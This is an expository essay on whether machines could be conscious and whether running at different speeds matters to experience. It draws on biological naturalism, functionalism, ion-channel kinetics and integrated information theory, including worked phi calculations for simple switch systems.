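Kleiner expects engineers to give machines most of the properties that Seth associates with life. Researchers already use predictive processing to design AI systems, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industry in mind. Kleiner thinks this leaves the biological naturalist with a dilemma. A machine may soon have the properties she says matter, and if she then switches to properties that machines still lack, her theory changes every time engineers make progress. She could seem to be doing this if she excluded the analog chip by switching from continuous time to metabolism, although Seth stresses metabolism from the start.

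Kleiner's solution is to redefine biological naturalism. In his original version of functionalism, Hilary Putnam held that to be capable of feeling pain is to have a certain organisation, which he described as a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Kleiner allows any kind of mathematical description in place of the machine, and then defines biological naturalism as the claim that no such description captures what conscious beings have in common.

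Under this definition, the argument from time no longer supports biological naturalism. The equation for a cell's membrane describes continuous change mathematically, so if experience needed such change, that would favour Kleiner's wider functionalism. Speed could also matter on the wider view. The fast chip would not fit a description that gave the membrane's time constant as 10 milliseconds, but it would fit one that gave only the ratio of that constant to the others. Seth accepts part of this, saying that analog computing and dynamical systems theory are compatible with functionalism in the broad sense.

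### What counts as computation

Ruffini, in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, thinks that much of the dispute comes from using one word in three ways. "Computation" can mean the manipulation of symbols by digital computers, or whatever a Turing machine can do, or a relation between two systems that change over time. He prefers the last. On his definition, system $A$ computes system $B$ if there are simplified descriptions of both that have identical dynamics:

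$$C(A) \cong C(B)$$

In this sense, a computer that forecasts ocean currents and the ocean itself compute each other. The brain's electrical rhythms also count as computation. Ruffini argues that denying that consciousness is computation would mean denying that it has anything to do with how physical systems change, which no neuroscientist would do.

This definition doesn't settle whether speed matters, because it depends on what counts as identical. If the two descriptions have to match second by second, a fast run and a slow run are different computations. If they can use different units of time, uniform rescaling makes no difference. If they only have to pass through the same states in the same order, even a run at an irregular speed will match. Choosing one of these criteria means choosing the absolute-rate, proportion or order-only view, respectively. Ruffini does think that a system's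 material affects how fast its computations run and how they connect with its surroundings, and that both shape the character of any experience it has.

He also relies on the idea that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. Seth is willing to grant a similar claim, that a Turing machine could compute any function a physical system computes, but he isn't convinced that everything a physical system does is computation. For example, digestion isn't a computation just because a computer could simulate it.

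Ruffini challenges step 3 most directly by suggesting that continuity is probably a feature of our models and not of nature. If he is right, brains don't run in strictly continuous time either. But this wouldn't prove that only order matters, because even if time passes in tiny steps, the number of steps between two spikes could still affect what happens next.

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out. They put "physical time matters" in the mildest group, which leaves digital consciousness possible. They compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm laid out along a wall. The description preserves the order of the computer's states but doesn't go through them in time, so the two seem to be different processes. Functionalists may therefore have their own reasons to include time in the definition of computation.

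The mild classification fits an argument that is only about timing. A digital machine can meet a timetable, as SpiNNaker does when it simulates cortex in real time. But Seth's steps also draw on two objections that Campero and colleagues classify separately. The first is that experience needs analog processing, which would rule out digital machines but not neuromorphic ones. The second is that biological function is too entangled with its material for software to reproduce. Campero and colleagues place Seth under this second objection, which they treat as a serious practical obstacle and not a proof of impossibility. If experience depends on timing, a digital simulator on a strict schedule could still qualify. If it depends on continuity, the analog chip could qualify at 1,000 times biological speed. A requirement of living metabolism would exclude all three machines at any speed.

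## The view that experience depends on the rates of ion channels and chemistry

Molecules in a living cell change shape, react and spread through water at rates that depend on their structure and on the temperature. These rates limit how fast the cell's metabolism can run and how fast a neuron can work. If experience depends on this chemistry, perhaps it also depends on its speed, which would give the absolute-rate view a physical basis.

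### Where the brain's speeds come from

Neurons fire because of ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let charged atoms through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley added two kinds of channel to the equation for a leaky membrane, based on their experiments with the giant nerve fibre of a squid:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L) + I$$

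Sodium ions flow in and drive the voltage up, potassium ions flow out and bring it back down, and $g_L$ is the leak. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe the channels' gates: $m$ the gates that open the sodium channels, $h$ the gates that later block them, and $n$ the gates of the potassium channels. All three follow equations of the same form, such as

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha_m(1-m) - \beta_m m$$

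where $\alpha_m$ is the rate at which closed gates open and $\beta_m$ the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage. The gates approach their final state with a time constant of $1/(\alpha_m+\beta_m)$.

At the resting voltage, Hodgkin and Huxley's formulas give time constants of about 0.24 milliseconds for $m$, 5.5 for $n$ and 8.5 for $h$. These values are for 6.3°C, and the gates in a warm mammalian brain are several times faster. Because $m$ is much faster than $n$ and $h$, the sodium channels open before the other gates respond, and this lag produces the spike. If all the gates were equally fast, the opposing currents would largely cancel.

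A gate has to get over an energy barrier to change shape, which happens when random jostling by the surrounding molecules supplies enough energy. The rate is roughly

$$k = A\,e^{-\Delta G/RT}$$

where $\Delta G$ is the height of the barrier, $T$ the temperature, $R$ the gas constant and $A$ a constant for that protein. To make a gate 1,000 times faster at body temperature, the barrier would have to fall by $RT\ln 1000$, or about 18 kilojoules per mole. That is around the strength of a single hydrogen bond, so it might be a modest change to one protein. But every gate, receptor and enzyme in the cell would need its own redesign.

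Other steps in the brain's activity take anything from under a microsecond to minutes.

| Process | Typical time | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter crosses the gap at a synapse | under a microsecond | diffusion over about 20 nanometres |
| Sodium channels open | a fraction of a millisecond | a protein changing shape |
| Current through a fast excitatory receptor dies away | a few milliseconds | the receptor closing |
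| Spike travels 10 centimetres at 10 metres per second | 10 milliseconds | the axon's thickness and insulation |
| Dopamine changes how readily a cell fires | hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | chains of reactions inside the cell |
| Local blood flow rises after activity increases | one to two seconds | blood vessels widening |

Even very small models of neural activity need several different timescales. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a network of five neurons. The input at each synapse rose within 2 milliseconds and faded with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and a synapse that had just carried a spike needed about a second to recover its strength.

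### Why one change can't speed them all up

Some signals in the brain have to spread by diffusion. Nitric oxide, for example, is a small gas molecule that passes straight through cell membranes, so it can affect neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released it. A diffusing molecule wanders at random, and the typical time it takes to get a distance $L$ from its starting point is

$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{6D}$$

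The diffusion coefficient $D$ of a small gas molecule in water is around 3,000 square micrometres per second. At that value, nitric oxide takes about 6 nanoseconds to travel 10 nanometres, but more than half a second to travel 100 micrometres. (Cells remove nitric oxide quickly, so much of it never gets that far.)

At a speed-up factor of 1,000, the longer trip would have to take about half a millisecond. That would require a diffusion coefficient of 3 million, which no watery tissue could provide. Alternatively, the molecule could travel a distance about 32 times shorter, or 3.2 micrometres, because diffusion time is proportional to the square of distance.

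If the whole brain were shrunk 32 times in every dimension, diffusion would be 1,000 times faster, but the other processes would speed up less or not at all. In an axon with an insulating sheath, signals travel at a speed roughly proportional to the axon's thickness, so a fibre 32 times shorter and 32 times thinner would take just as long to carry a spike. In a bare axon, speed depends on the square root of thickness, so the spike would arrive only 5.6 times sooner. The channel gates would not speed up at all, since their energy barriers would be the same. The gap at a synapse would be about 0.6 nanometres wide, enough for two water molecules side by side.

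Faster ion-channel gates alone wouldn't let a neuron run 1,000 times faster, because the charge that makes a spike would also have to cross the membrane in a thousandth of the time. Unless the membrane's capacitance fell, this would take 1,000 times as much current. Adding channels of the same kind couldn't supply that much. A square micrometre of squid axon has a few hundred sodium channels, and because each is about 10 nanometres across, at most 10,000 would fit even if the membrane contained nothing else.

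The energy supply sets another limit. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If each spike still used the same energy, a brain running 1,000 times faster would use 20 kilowatts, enough to heat its tissue by about 4°C every second. Its blood flow would have to rise from about 0.75 to 750 litres per minute. Warming the brain speeds up most of its reactions, but by different amounts, and only within the narrow temperature range that its proteins can survive.

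No single change could make living tissue run at 1,000 times its normal speed, and probably no combination of changes could either. These limits explain why brains run at the speeds they do, but they don't show whether those speeds matter to experience.

### Rates that shape what a brain does

Nitric oxide's half-second delay could matter in three ways. It could affect what the brain does, for example by determining which synapses the gas reaches in time to change them. It could be a sign of the right kind of process, since we would expect a molecule diffusing through tissue to take half a second to travel 100 micrometres. Or, as the absolute-rate view has to claim, experience could require the half-second itself, so that a system with the same process and proportions would have no experience if the delay were half a millisecond.

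In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao gives one of the fullest arguments that rates affect function. She argues that what a brain does greatly restricts what it could be made of, and she objects to replacing neurons with electronic parts on this basis. She thinks a neuron's "output" should include changes inside the cell, because they affect how the cell responds next time.

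She also argues that the brain's metabolism and its information processing are inseparable. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy but also carries signals between them. It breaks down into adenosine, which also has signalling effects. Neurons respond to the related molecule guanosine too, but its effects only partly overlap with those of adenosine, so one can't simply replace the other. A chip that reproduced only a neuron's spikes would leave out this chemistry.

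Speed matters to Cao's argument because behaviour is partly defined by when it happens, and because many mental states have to keep time with other processes or with the environment. She refers here to Dennett, whose point was only about relative speed. Cao's argument is about whether a silicon duplicate of a brain is possible, and she sets aside whether two systems with the same organisation must have the same experience. Her argument therefore doesn't imply that such a duplicate, if built, would feel nothing.

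In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) also uses timing as his simplest example of why he thinks there is no such thing as a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. A replacement part that takes a millisecond longer than the original is functionally similar to it but not the same. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how accurate the timing of a "perfect" duplicate would have to be, because there are only degrees of similarity.

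This weakens the argument in which we slowed the modelled minute by 1% at a time, which assumed that each slowing made no functional difference. Godfrey-Smith counts the total time a process takes as functionally relevant, along with whether parallel processes stay in step. Each slowing keeps the processes in step but lengthens the total time.

Godfrey-Smith adds that if the process behind an experience goes on for another millisecond, the experience is slightly different. By that standard, the 60-millisecond run and the one-minute run would have quite different experiences, at least in length, but this wouldn't mean that either run lacked experience. He also doubts that there is a sharp line between systems that have experience and systems that don't, which fits badly with the idea of a critical speed.

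### Rates as signs of the right process

Godfrey-Smith thinks biology matters mainly because of what living matter is like at very small scales. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he describes the inside of a cell as a storm of molecules, a phrase he borrows from the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The working parts of a cell are too weak to overcome these collisions, so they work by nudging random movements in useful directions. Hoffmann thinks devices that work this way can run entirely by themselves only at the scale of nanometres.

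In a living system, information processing is integrated with metabolism, whereas a computer processes information without a metabolism. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot could genuinely perceive and learn, in a broad sense. But its finer workings would be so different from ours that he sees no reason to think it would have experience like ours. He says explicitly that his view does not depend on particular chemical elements or molecules.

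He doesn't say that particular speeds are what matters, either. Brunet and Halina (2020), in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, summarise his position as resting on the scale, context and randomness of living activity. A metabolism has typical speeds, but they vary enormously. The enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide handles only a few molecules a second, while an enzyme in our red blood cells can handle about a million. We can't tell how fast a creature thinks just from knowing that it has a metabolism.

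The other part of Godfrey-Smith's view concerns brain waves, the rhythmic electrical activity of many neurons at once. He draws on experiments with flies. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved shapes past flies and recorded waves of 20 to 30 cycles a second that seemed to track what the fly was attending to. In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the large one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object more attractive, the 20-to-30-cycle waves synchronized with the small object's flicker instead.

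Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on the combination of signals between particular cells and these more diffuse patterns. Sights, touches and moods can all affect a pattern that involves much of the brain, which might explain why they come together in a single overall feeling. The philosopher Ned Block has asked him why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience if such rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith does not yet have an answer.

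Human brains also have waves of 20 to 30 cycles a second. This may be because fly and human neurons have similar channels and receptors, with similar time constants, which is a simpler explanation than the frequency itself being special. In a network running at 1,000 times biological speed, the same waves would have 20,000 to 30,000 cycles a second and could synchronize with a flicker that was also 1,000 times faster. Godfrey-Smith requires an artificial system to have such patterns physically, not just represent them, but he doesn't specify a frequency. BrainScaleS-2 may not meet his requirement for a reason unrelated to speed, since its neurons affect one another through wiring and not through a shared electric field.

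Block suggests that experience might depend on the way brains constantly switch between electrical and chemical signals. The chemical steps slow the brain down, but they probably help it learn. A nervous system with only direct electrical connections might be very fast, as Godfrey-Smith notes, but it would probably have trouble rewiring itself through learning. If Block is right, the slowness of synapses could be a side effect of the signaling that experience depends on, and not itself necessary for experience.

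Searle's position is harder to apply to speed because he says less about what is required. In 1980 he wrote that thinking requires a machine with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* considers three readings of this phrase. The first is that the machine needs all of a brain's causal powers, but then duplicating a Chinese speaker's brain would mean copying all her memories, which can't be necessary for understanding Chinese. The second is that the machine must be a brain in the strict sense, but an artificial heart can do a heart's job without strictly being a heart. The third, which the paper favours, is that the machine needs only the powers relevant to whatever we want to explain.

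The paper illustrates this with a forest fire. A computer can simulate the fire with numbers that stand for empty, unburned and burning patches, but nothing burns. If someone instead arranges matches on a board so that each one lights its neighbours, the board counts as a duplicate, because heat spreads from match to match. The matches would burn out in a minute or two, while a forest can burn for days, so at least in this example a duplicate can have the relevant causal powers without running at the same speed as the original.

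### Whether any particular speed is required

Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Searle all support the idea that a mind depends on its material in some way, and Godfrey-Smith and Cao also think that timing affects function. None of them argues that experience requires a particular speed, so a defender of the absolute-rate view has to add to their arguments.

Real brains can't run much faster than they do, but that alone doesn't show that experience depends on their speed. Cao gives the example of the brain's greyish-pink colour, which plays no part in how the brain works. Probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate may be impossible, yet nobody would conclude that experience depends on being greyish-pink. A brain's speed could likewise be an unavoidable result of using the right materials that contributes nothing by itself.

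A stronger defence would identify a power that a brain loses when everything in it speeds up or slows down, just as a magnet waved by hand moves too slowly to produce visible light. That power might depend on the randomness that Godfrey-Smith emphasises. If a protein takes 0.2 milliseconds to change shape and water molecules hit it a trillion times a second, it undergoes 200 million collisions during the change. If the change took 0.2 microseconds at the same temperature, there would be only 200,000. Speeding up the neuron would therefore change its speed relative to the molecular motion around it. But 200,000 random collisions is still a great many, and no one has given a reason to think that this ratio matters to experience.

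### Simulating the slow chemistry

A functionalist can respond to all these arguments by adding the missing chemistry to the simulation. For nitric oxide, the program could calculate the concentration $c$ at each point in the tissue from

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = D\nabla^2 c - \lambda c$$

where the first term on the right describes diffusion and $\lambda$ is the rate at which cells remove the gas. The modelled gas would take half a second of model time to spread 100 micrometres, and at a speed-up factor of 1,000 the machine would calculate this in half a millisecond. Nothing has to diffuse faster, because the only things moving are electrical signals in the computer. If rates matter because of their effect on function, this solves the problem, provided the program includes all the relevant chemistry.

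Block doubted that a chip could imitate processes like the slow spread of transmitters between cells "in real time in a small space". This is a serious problem for replacing neurons in a living brain, where each replacement has to fit inside the head and work in real time. A simulation of the whole brain avoids the problem because it can be larger and run slower than a brain.

Cao's objection about the amount of computing required is harder to answer. She points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computing. Such programs move every atom in steps of about two femtoseconds, so one millisecond takes 500 billion steps. Even special-purpose machines simulate only around 100 microseconds a day for a single protein in water. At that rate, one second would take nearly 30 years. If experience depended on atomic detail, a faithful simulation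 of a brain would be extremely slow, and the fast runs would all omit some of what it depends on. In Campero and colleagues' classification, this would be a practical obstacle.

To save computation, most simulations calculate average concentrations instead of following individual molecules. Experiments could help show whether the averages leave out anything important. For instance, biologists could check whether random differences in the behaviour of a few molecules change what a neuron does.

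Godfrey-Smith thinks the chemical process itself has to be present, so simulating the chemistry in a program would not satisfy him. But he would have the same objection to a simulation that ran at the speed of a brain.

### Which property matters, and why

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property of living things a computer lacks, or why that property should matter. He divides biological naturalism into two kinds. According to the first, ordinary computers could never match the general abilities of a conscious animal, such as remembering things or picking out objects by sight. According to the second, a computer might have all these abilities but still lack some low-level process that experience requires.

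If experience depends on general abilities, speed is a problem only for a machine that is too slow for its surroundings, as in Dennett's argument. A speed requirement based on a low-level process, however, has to distinguish between systems that are psychologically alike. For example, two simulated frogs, each in a simulated pond that runs at the frog's own speed, could see, learn and hunt in exactly the same way even if one ran 1,000 times faster than the other. Someone who says that only the slower frog has experience treats experience as making no difference to psychology. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out such positions, but he thinks their defenders have to argue for them.

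He also argues that the universe probably contains many intelligent species with different biologies, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only ours, or only a few like ours, were conscious. A strict speed requirement would make the coincidence even stranger. Creatures on a cold planet might have chemistry ten times slower than ours, and it seems arbitrary to deny them experience because their planet is cold.

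Schwitzgebel suggests that Searle thinks machines lack a low-level process and that Godfrey-Smith thinks they lack certain abilities, though he admits that their positions are often ambiguous. The second description doesn't fit Godfrey-Smith very well, because he grants that machines can have many of the general abilities and says that differences in behaviour are only consequences of the internal differences that matter.

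Godfrey-Smith tries to explain why his chosen property matters by linking widespread brain activity to the unified feel of experience. He criticises Block for not explaining how switching between electrical and chemical signals would help to account for experience. Christian de Weerd's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities finds this problem throughout the literature: defenders offer tentative reasons for their favourite biological properties, and nobody has said what a full explanation should look like. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, objects that Godfrey-Smith's explanation rests on a mistaken view of metabolism, which Rosenberg thinks is divided into modules. If metabolism has fairly separate parts, it is less obvious that thinking has to involve all of it.

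It is even harder to explain why experience would require a particular speed. Godfrey-Smith can at least point to a resemblance between a widespread pattern and a unified experience, but it is hard to see what feature of experience a sodium channel's opening time of 0.2 milliseconds would explain that an opening time of 0.2 microseconds would not.

### Replaying a brain's activity

A biological naturalist could try to show directly that computation isn't enough for experience, without naming the missing property. Gidon and colleagues built their five-neuron network for this purpose. It had a light sensor and two input nodes. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated only one node and made only one neuron fire.

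They recorded the voltage of all five neurons under green light and then replayed the recording with a simulated voltage clamp, which injects current to correct any difference between a neuron's voltage and a target. With the clamp on, the neurons fired in the green pattern even under red light. The network could no longer respond differently to different colours, so it no longer performed the original computation.

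Then they showed the network green light with the clamp still on. The neurons followed the recorded pattern by themselves, so the clamp injected no current, and each neuron affected the others just as it would have with the clamp off. If this computation, or some much more complex one, produces experience, then switching on the clamp should change or end the experience, because it removes the computation. Yet the clamp does nothing to the neurons. Gidon and colleagues consider this a reason to doubt that experience comes from computation.

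The five neurons presumably had no experience to lose, so the simulation shows only that the situation is possible. But it makes the problem of unrealised possibilities harder to avoid, because the neurons cause one another to fire in the same way whether the clamp is on or off. In Salom's example, by contrast, the computing head and the copying head produce their marks from different causes.

Functionalists could reply that the clamp only hides the neurons' other possible responses, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it won't break if someone drops the box. Gidon and colleagues would answer that the clamp has become part of the system, because the system as a whole no longer responds to red light. The two sides would then disagree about where the system ends, a question functionalists need to settle anyway.

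The argument poses the same difficulty at any speed, whether the network runs in biological real time or 1,000 times faster, as long as the clamp reacts much faster than the neurons.

Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience may depend on how the physical material would respond in other conditions, such as a different temperature, acidity or pressure, rather than on computation. Warming a brain changes how its ion channels behave, but warming a computer that simulates the brain has no effect on the simulated spikes until the computer fails. A simulation would differ from a brain in this respect even if it ran at exactly the brain's speed. A fast analog chip would be closer to the brain than the simulation is, because its circuits drift as they warm up.

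## Integrated information theory and the effect of clock speed

Under green light, Gidon and colleagues' clamp removed only an ability that the network wasn't using. In integrated information theory, such unused abilities matter to experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare a neuron that happens to be silent with one that a drug has switched off. They hold that only the first contributes to experience, because only it could still respond to its inputs and affect other cells.

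Integrated information theory measures a system's causal power over itself at the time step where that power is greatest (the system's temporal grain), so it has its own implications for the effect of clock speed.

### Measuring a system's power over itself

Tononi and Koch begin with features that they think every experience has, then look for physical systems with matching features. One feature is unity. For example, seeing the word HONEYMOON is more than seeing HONEY on the left and MOON on the right. Another is a definite speed. Each experience covers perhaps a hundred milliseconds, and no second experience runs alongside it in steps of a microsecond or an hour.

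To apply the theory, we describe a system as a set of units, each with a few possible states, such as on and off. We then put the system into each possible state and record what it does next, which gives a table of transition probabilities. If cutting the system in two would change the table, its parts have some power together that they lack separately.

Two switches, A and B, are enough to show the calculation. At every update, A takes B's old state and B takes A's, and each copy goes wrong 1% of the time. If A is on and B is off, the next state should be A off and B on, which happens with probability $p = 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$. Now suppose we cut the connection from A to B and feed B a random signal instead. B then ends up in the right state only half the time, and the probability falls to $p_{\text{cut}} = 0.495$. The loss is

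$$\varphi = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}} = 0.9801 \times \log_2 1.98 \approx 0.966$$

The unit of measurement is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. Working backwards from the present state to the likeliest previous one gives the same figure here. The full calculation compares more ways of cutting the system, then derives a causal structure from what each group of units specifies about the past and future and how these specifications overlap. Adding up the $\varphi$ values of all the parts of this structure gives $\Phi$. In the theory, $\Phi$ is the amount of experience and the structure is what the experience is like.

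$\Phi$ depends heavily on wiring. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two networks of six on-off units each. One passes signals mostly in one direction and has a $\Phi$ of 0.48 ibits. The other has many loops and varied connections, and its $\Phi$ is 11,452.

### Choosing the time step

If we instead describe the two switches in steps of two updates, each switch gets its own earlier state back, so the table describes two separate memory cells. Cutting the connection between them doesn't change the table, so $\varphi$ is zero. After three updates, the switches have again exchanged states, but each state has been copied three times, with a chance of error each time, and $\varphi$ is about 0.90. $\varphi$ is highest for steps of one update, so that is the pair's temporal grain.

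In 2016 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and colleagues used small model networks to show that causal power can peak at a coarser scale than the finest one, in time as well as in space. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) makes the same kind of comparison for groups of elements treated as closed boxes, counting only each box's inputs and outputs.

A brain's grain should also be well above the finest timescale. A neuron's voltage hardly changes in a microsecond, so cutting its connections would barely affect its state a microsecond later. Over an hour, the exact pattern of firing at the start leaves little trace in the exact pattern at the end. The connections must therefore make the most difference at some timescale in between.

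According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the candidate units in a brain range from whole regions down to atoms, and the candidate time steps from minutes to microseconds or less. The theory counts only the set of units that gives the whole system the highest $\varphi$. Each unit must also be more integrated than any part of itself. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) illustrates the rule with minicolumns, groups of 100 to 1,000 neurons. If these are the units of a conscious brain, the single neurons inside them are not also units, because including both would count the same causal power twice.

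### The same two switches at 1 kHz and 1 MHz

Suppose a clock makes the switches update 1,000 times a second, and an engineer raises the rate to a million. If each copy still goes wrong 1% of the time, every entry in the table stays the same, because the entries are probabilities for one update and don't depend on how long it takes. $\varphi$ is 0.966 at both speeds, and the causal structure is identical. The grain is still one update, which now lasts a microsecond instead of a millisecond.

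Chandaria and colleagues explain that the theory implies that two systems with the same causal structure have the same experience, even if they are made of different materials. The fast and slow switches should therefore have the same experience, presumably a minuscule one.

This also holds for a system that changes smoothly, provided that its random disturbances speed up along with everything else. At a speed-up factor of $s$, the fast system is as likely to make a given change in a time $\delta$ as the original is in a time $s\delta$, so

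$$\varphi_{\text{fast}}(\delta) = \varphi_{\text{original}}(s\delta)$$

Running the same hardware faster shifts the whole curve of $\varphi$ against step length to shorter times but doesn't change its height. If a brain has a grain of 30 milliseconds, a copy running a thousand times faster would have a grain of 30 microseconds and the same $\Phi$.

For uniform rescaling, integrated information theory agrees with the proportion view. It fits the order-only view less well. If the switches sometimes updated after a millisecond and sometimes after an hour, no single step length would contain exactly one update, so the table would become blurred and $\varphi$ would fall, even though the order of the states was the same.

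The rule also suggests answers to Shiller's two cases, though these are inferences from the two switches. If the switches updated once in a millennium and still made only 1% errors, their grain would be 1,000 years. One state would last the whole time, so the experience would have no gaps. But if a pair that normally updates every millisecond paused for 1,000 years, each switch would keep its state regardless of the other, and cutting the connection would change nothing. $\varphi$ would be zero during the pause, so there should be no experience until the updates resumed.

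### Errors at a fixed rate per second

Real hardware doesn't always make the same number of errors per update at every speed. Suppose that stray disturbances flip the state of each switch ten times a second on average, however fast the clock runs, and that there are no other errors. A second flip undoes the first, so the chance that a switch is in the wrong state at the end of a step of length $\delta$ is

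$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2\lambda\delta}\right)$$

with $\lambda$ equal to 10 per second. Changing the clock rate now changes the table.

| Clock rate | Length of one step | $\varphi$ with 1% errors per step | $\varphi$ with ten flips per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 1 microsecond | 0.966 | 0.99997 |
| 1 kHz | 1 millisecond | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 100 Hz | 10 milliseconds | 0.966 | 0.71 |
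| 10 Hz | 100 milliseconds | 0.966 | 0.06 |
| 1 Hz | 1 second | 0.966 | almost 0 |

The fast pair gains a little integrated information because disturbances rarely have time to interfere, while the slow pair loses nearly all of its own. If we ran the 1 kHz pair at 1/2,400 of its speed, each step would last 2.4 seconds, and disturbances would flip each switch about 24 times before the next update. The switches would pass on noise, and under the theory the pair would no longer exist as a single system.

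Slowing the pair down is enough to destroy its experience because $\varphi$ depends on how fast the pair runs compared with the disturbances acting on it. Unlike on the absolute-rate view, no particular rate is required. If we shielded the slow switches so that flips were 2,400 times rarer, $\varphi$ would return to 0.966.

Running faster can also cause errors. If a circuit approaches its new voltage with a time constant of 0.2 microseconds, less than 1% of the change remains after a one-microsecond step. At ten times that clock rate, about 61% remains when the next update begins, and many copies would fail. A real circuit may therefore have a best speed, because each step has too much noise at lower speeds and leaves the circuit too little time to respond at higher speeds.

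Errors can also affect what counts as a unit. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) analyses two unreliable AND gates, circuits that should switch on only when all their inputs are on. Depending on how reliable the gates are, treating them as one larger unit can give more causal power than treating them separately. A change of speed that altered the error rate could therefore change whether parts count separately or as one larger unit, as well as the amount of integrated information.

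### A chip with real connections

Since the theory is about physical causes, it doesn't require living cells. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. Tononi and Koch likewise see no reason why neuromorphic hardware couldn't one day approach our level of consciousness, as long as the hardware itself forms the network and doesn't just run software. The research they cite for this used Spikey, an early Heidelberg chip that ran about 10,000 times faster than biology, and they don't mention its speed as a problem.

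A chip like BrainScaleS-2 would have the grain of a brain divided by 1,000 only if its noise also ran 1,000 times faster. We can get a rough idea of what happens otherwise from a simple formula. Let $\tau_r$ be the time a circuit takes to respond to its neighbours and $\tau_n$ the time noise takes to wipe out the effect. The influence that remains after a step of length $\delta$ is roughly

$$f(\delta) = \left(1 - e^{-\delta/\tau_r}\right)e^{-\delta/\tau_n}$$

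It is greatest when

$$\delta = \tau_r \ln\left(1 + \frac{\tau_n}{\tau_r}\right)$$

This is much cruder than $\varphi$, but it also vanishes for very short and very long steps. If $\tau_r$ is 10 milliseconds and $\tau_n$ is 200 milliseconds, which are illustrative values, the best step is about 30 milliseconds. Dividing both by 1,000 reduces the best step to 30 microseconds and leaves the peak at 0.82. If only the circuits speed up, and $\tau_n$ stays at 200 milliseconds, the best step is about 99 microseconds and the peak rises to almost 1. The grain then shrinks by a factor of about 300 instead of 1,000, and the chip's causal structure is no longer quite the same as the original's.

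The chip's wiring could matter more than its noise, because spikes travel between its neuron circuits through shared digital channels. An analysis under the theory would have to include those channels, and at a finer grain the channels might divide the chip into smaller systems. The chip could copy a conscious network's spikes perfectly without copying its causal structure, even if it ran at biological speed.

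### A simulation on an ordinary computer

A digital simulation can include every connection in a brain, and we could calculate $\Phi$ for the simulated network. Tononi and Koch say this value is as virtual as the gravity in a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't pull on anything near the computer. The theory instead applies to the computer's transistors. Tononi and Koch suspect these would form many tiny systems of low $\Phi$, because each transistor connects directly to only a few others. Each system would have a grain as short as the computer's clock cycle. In their view, the machine as a whole would experience "next to nothing".

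The speed-up factor therefore has almost nothing to do with a simulation's experience. Suppose the one-minute and 40-hour runs use the same kind of processor, with a one-nanosecond clock cycle. The slower run takes more cycles to simulate each second of model time, but any grain close to one cycle long would last about a nanosecond in both runs.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, designed a basic stored-program computer to simulate a network of simple on-off units. The computer was also made of on-off units, and the example was small enough to analyse. Chandaria and colleagues report that the original network had four units, P, Q, R and S, with many connections back and forth and a $\Phi$ of 391.25 ibits. The computer needed 117 units to produce the same outputs, and its $\Phi$ was less than 6. Findlay and colleagues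 also found that this result didn't depend on what the simulated system did.

Under integrated information theory, we can't choose when to look at a system. We have to compare all the possible units and time steps and keep those with the most causal power. Someone could object that the computer has the right structure if we look at it only once per simulated step, when its output matches the network's. But matching outputs are not enough to show that this time step has the most causal power.

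A better functionalist reply is that the computer and the four-unit network follow different algorithms even though they behave alike, as Chandaria and colleagues point out. A functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters could therefore agree that the two might differ in experience. To convince her, the theory's defenders would need two systems that used the same algorithm. The two sides might not agree on what counts as the same algorithm when one of the systems is a program.

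The theory's conclusion is harder to accept when neurons are replaced one at a time. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses versions of that thought experiment against the claim that a digitally simulated brain would lack consciousness. If a tiny computer replaced each neuron, kept its connections and responded at the same speed, the table for the brain's neurons could remain exactly the same. But the theory requires each unit to be more integrated than its own parts, and a tiny computer that breaks up into separate groups of transistors might not be. The patient could then lose her experience without any neuron-sized part of her brain behaving differently. A proponent can accept this, since the theory doesn't claim that behaviour reveals experience, but it is a serious drawback.

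### How a fixed structure can account for flow

In Seth's argument, experience flows because the brain's activity is continuous. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) instead propose that an experienced stretch of time corresponds to a causal structure that exists all at once, in the system's current state, so the activity doesn't have to be spread over the same stretch of clock time.

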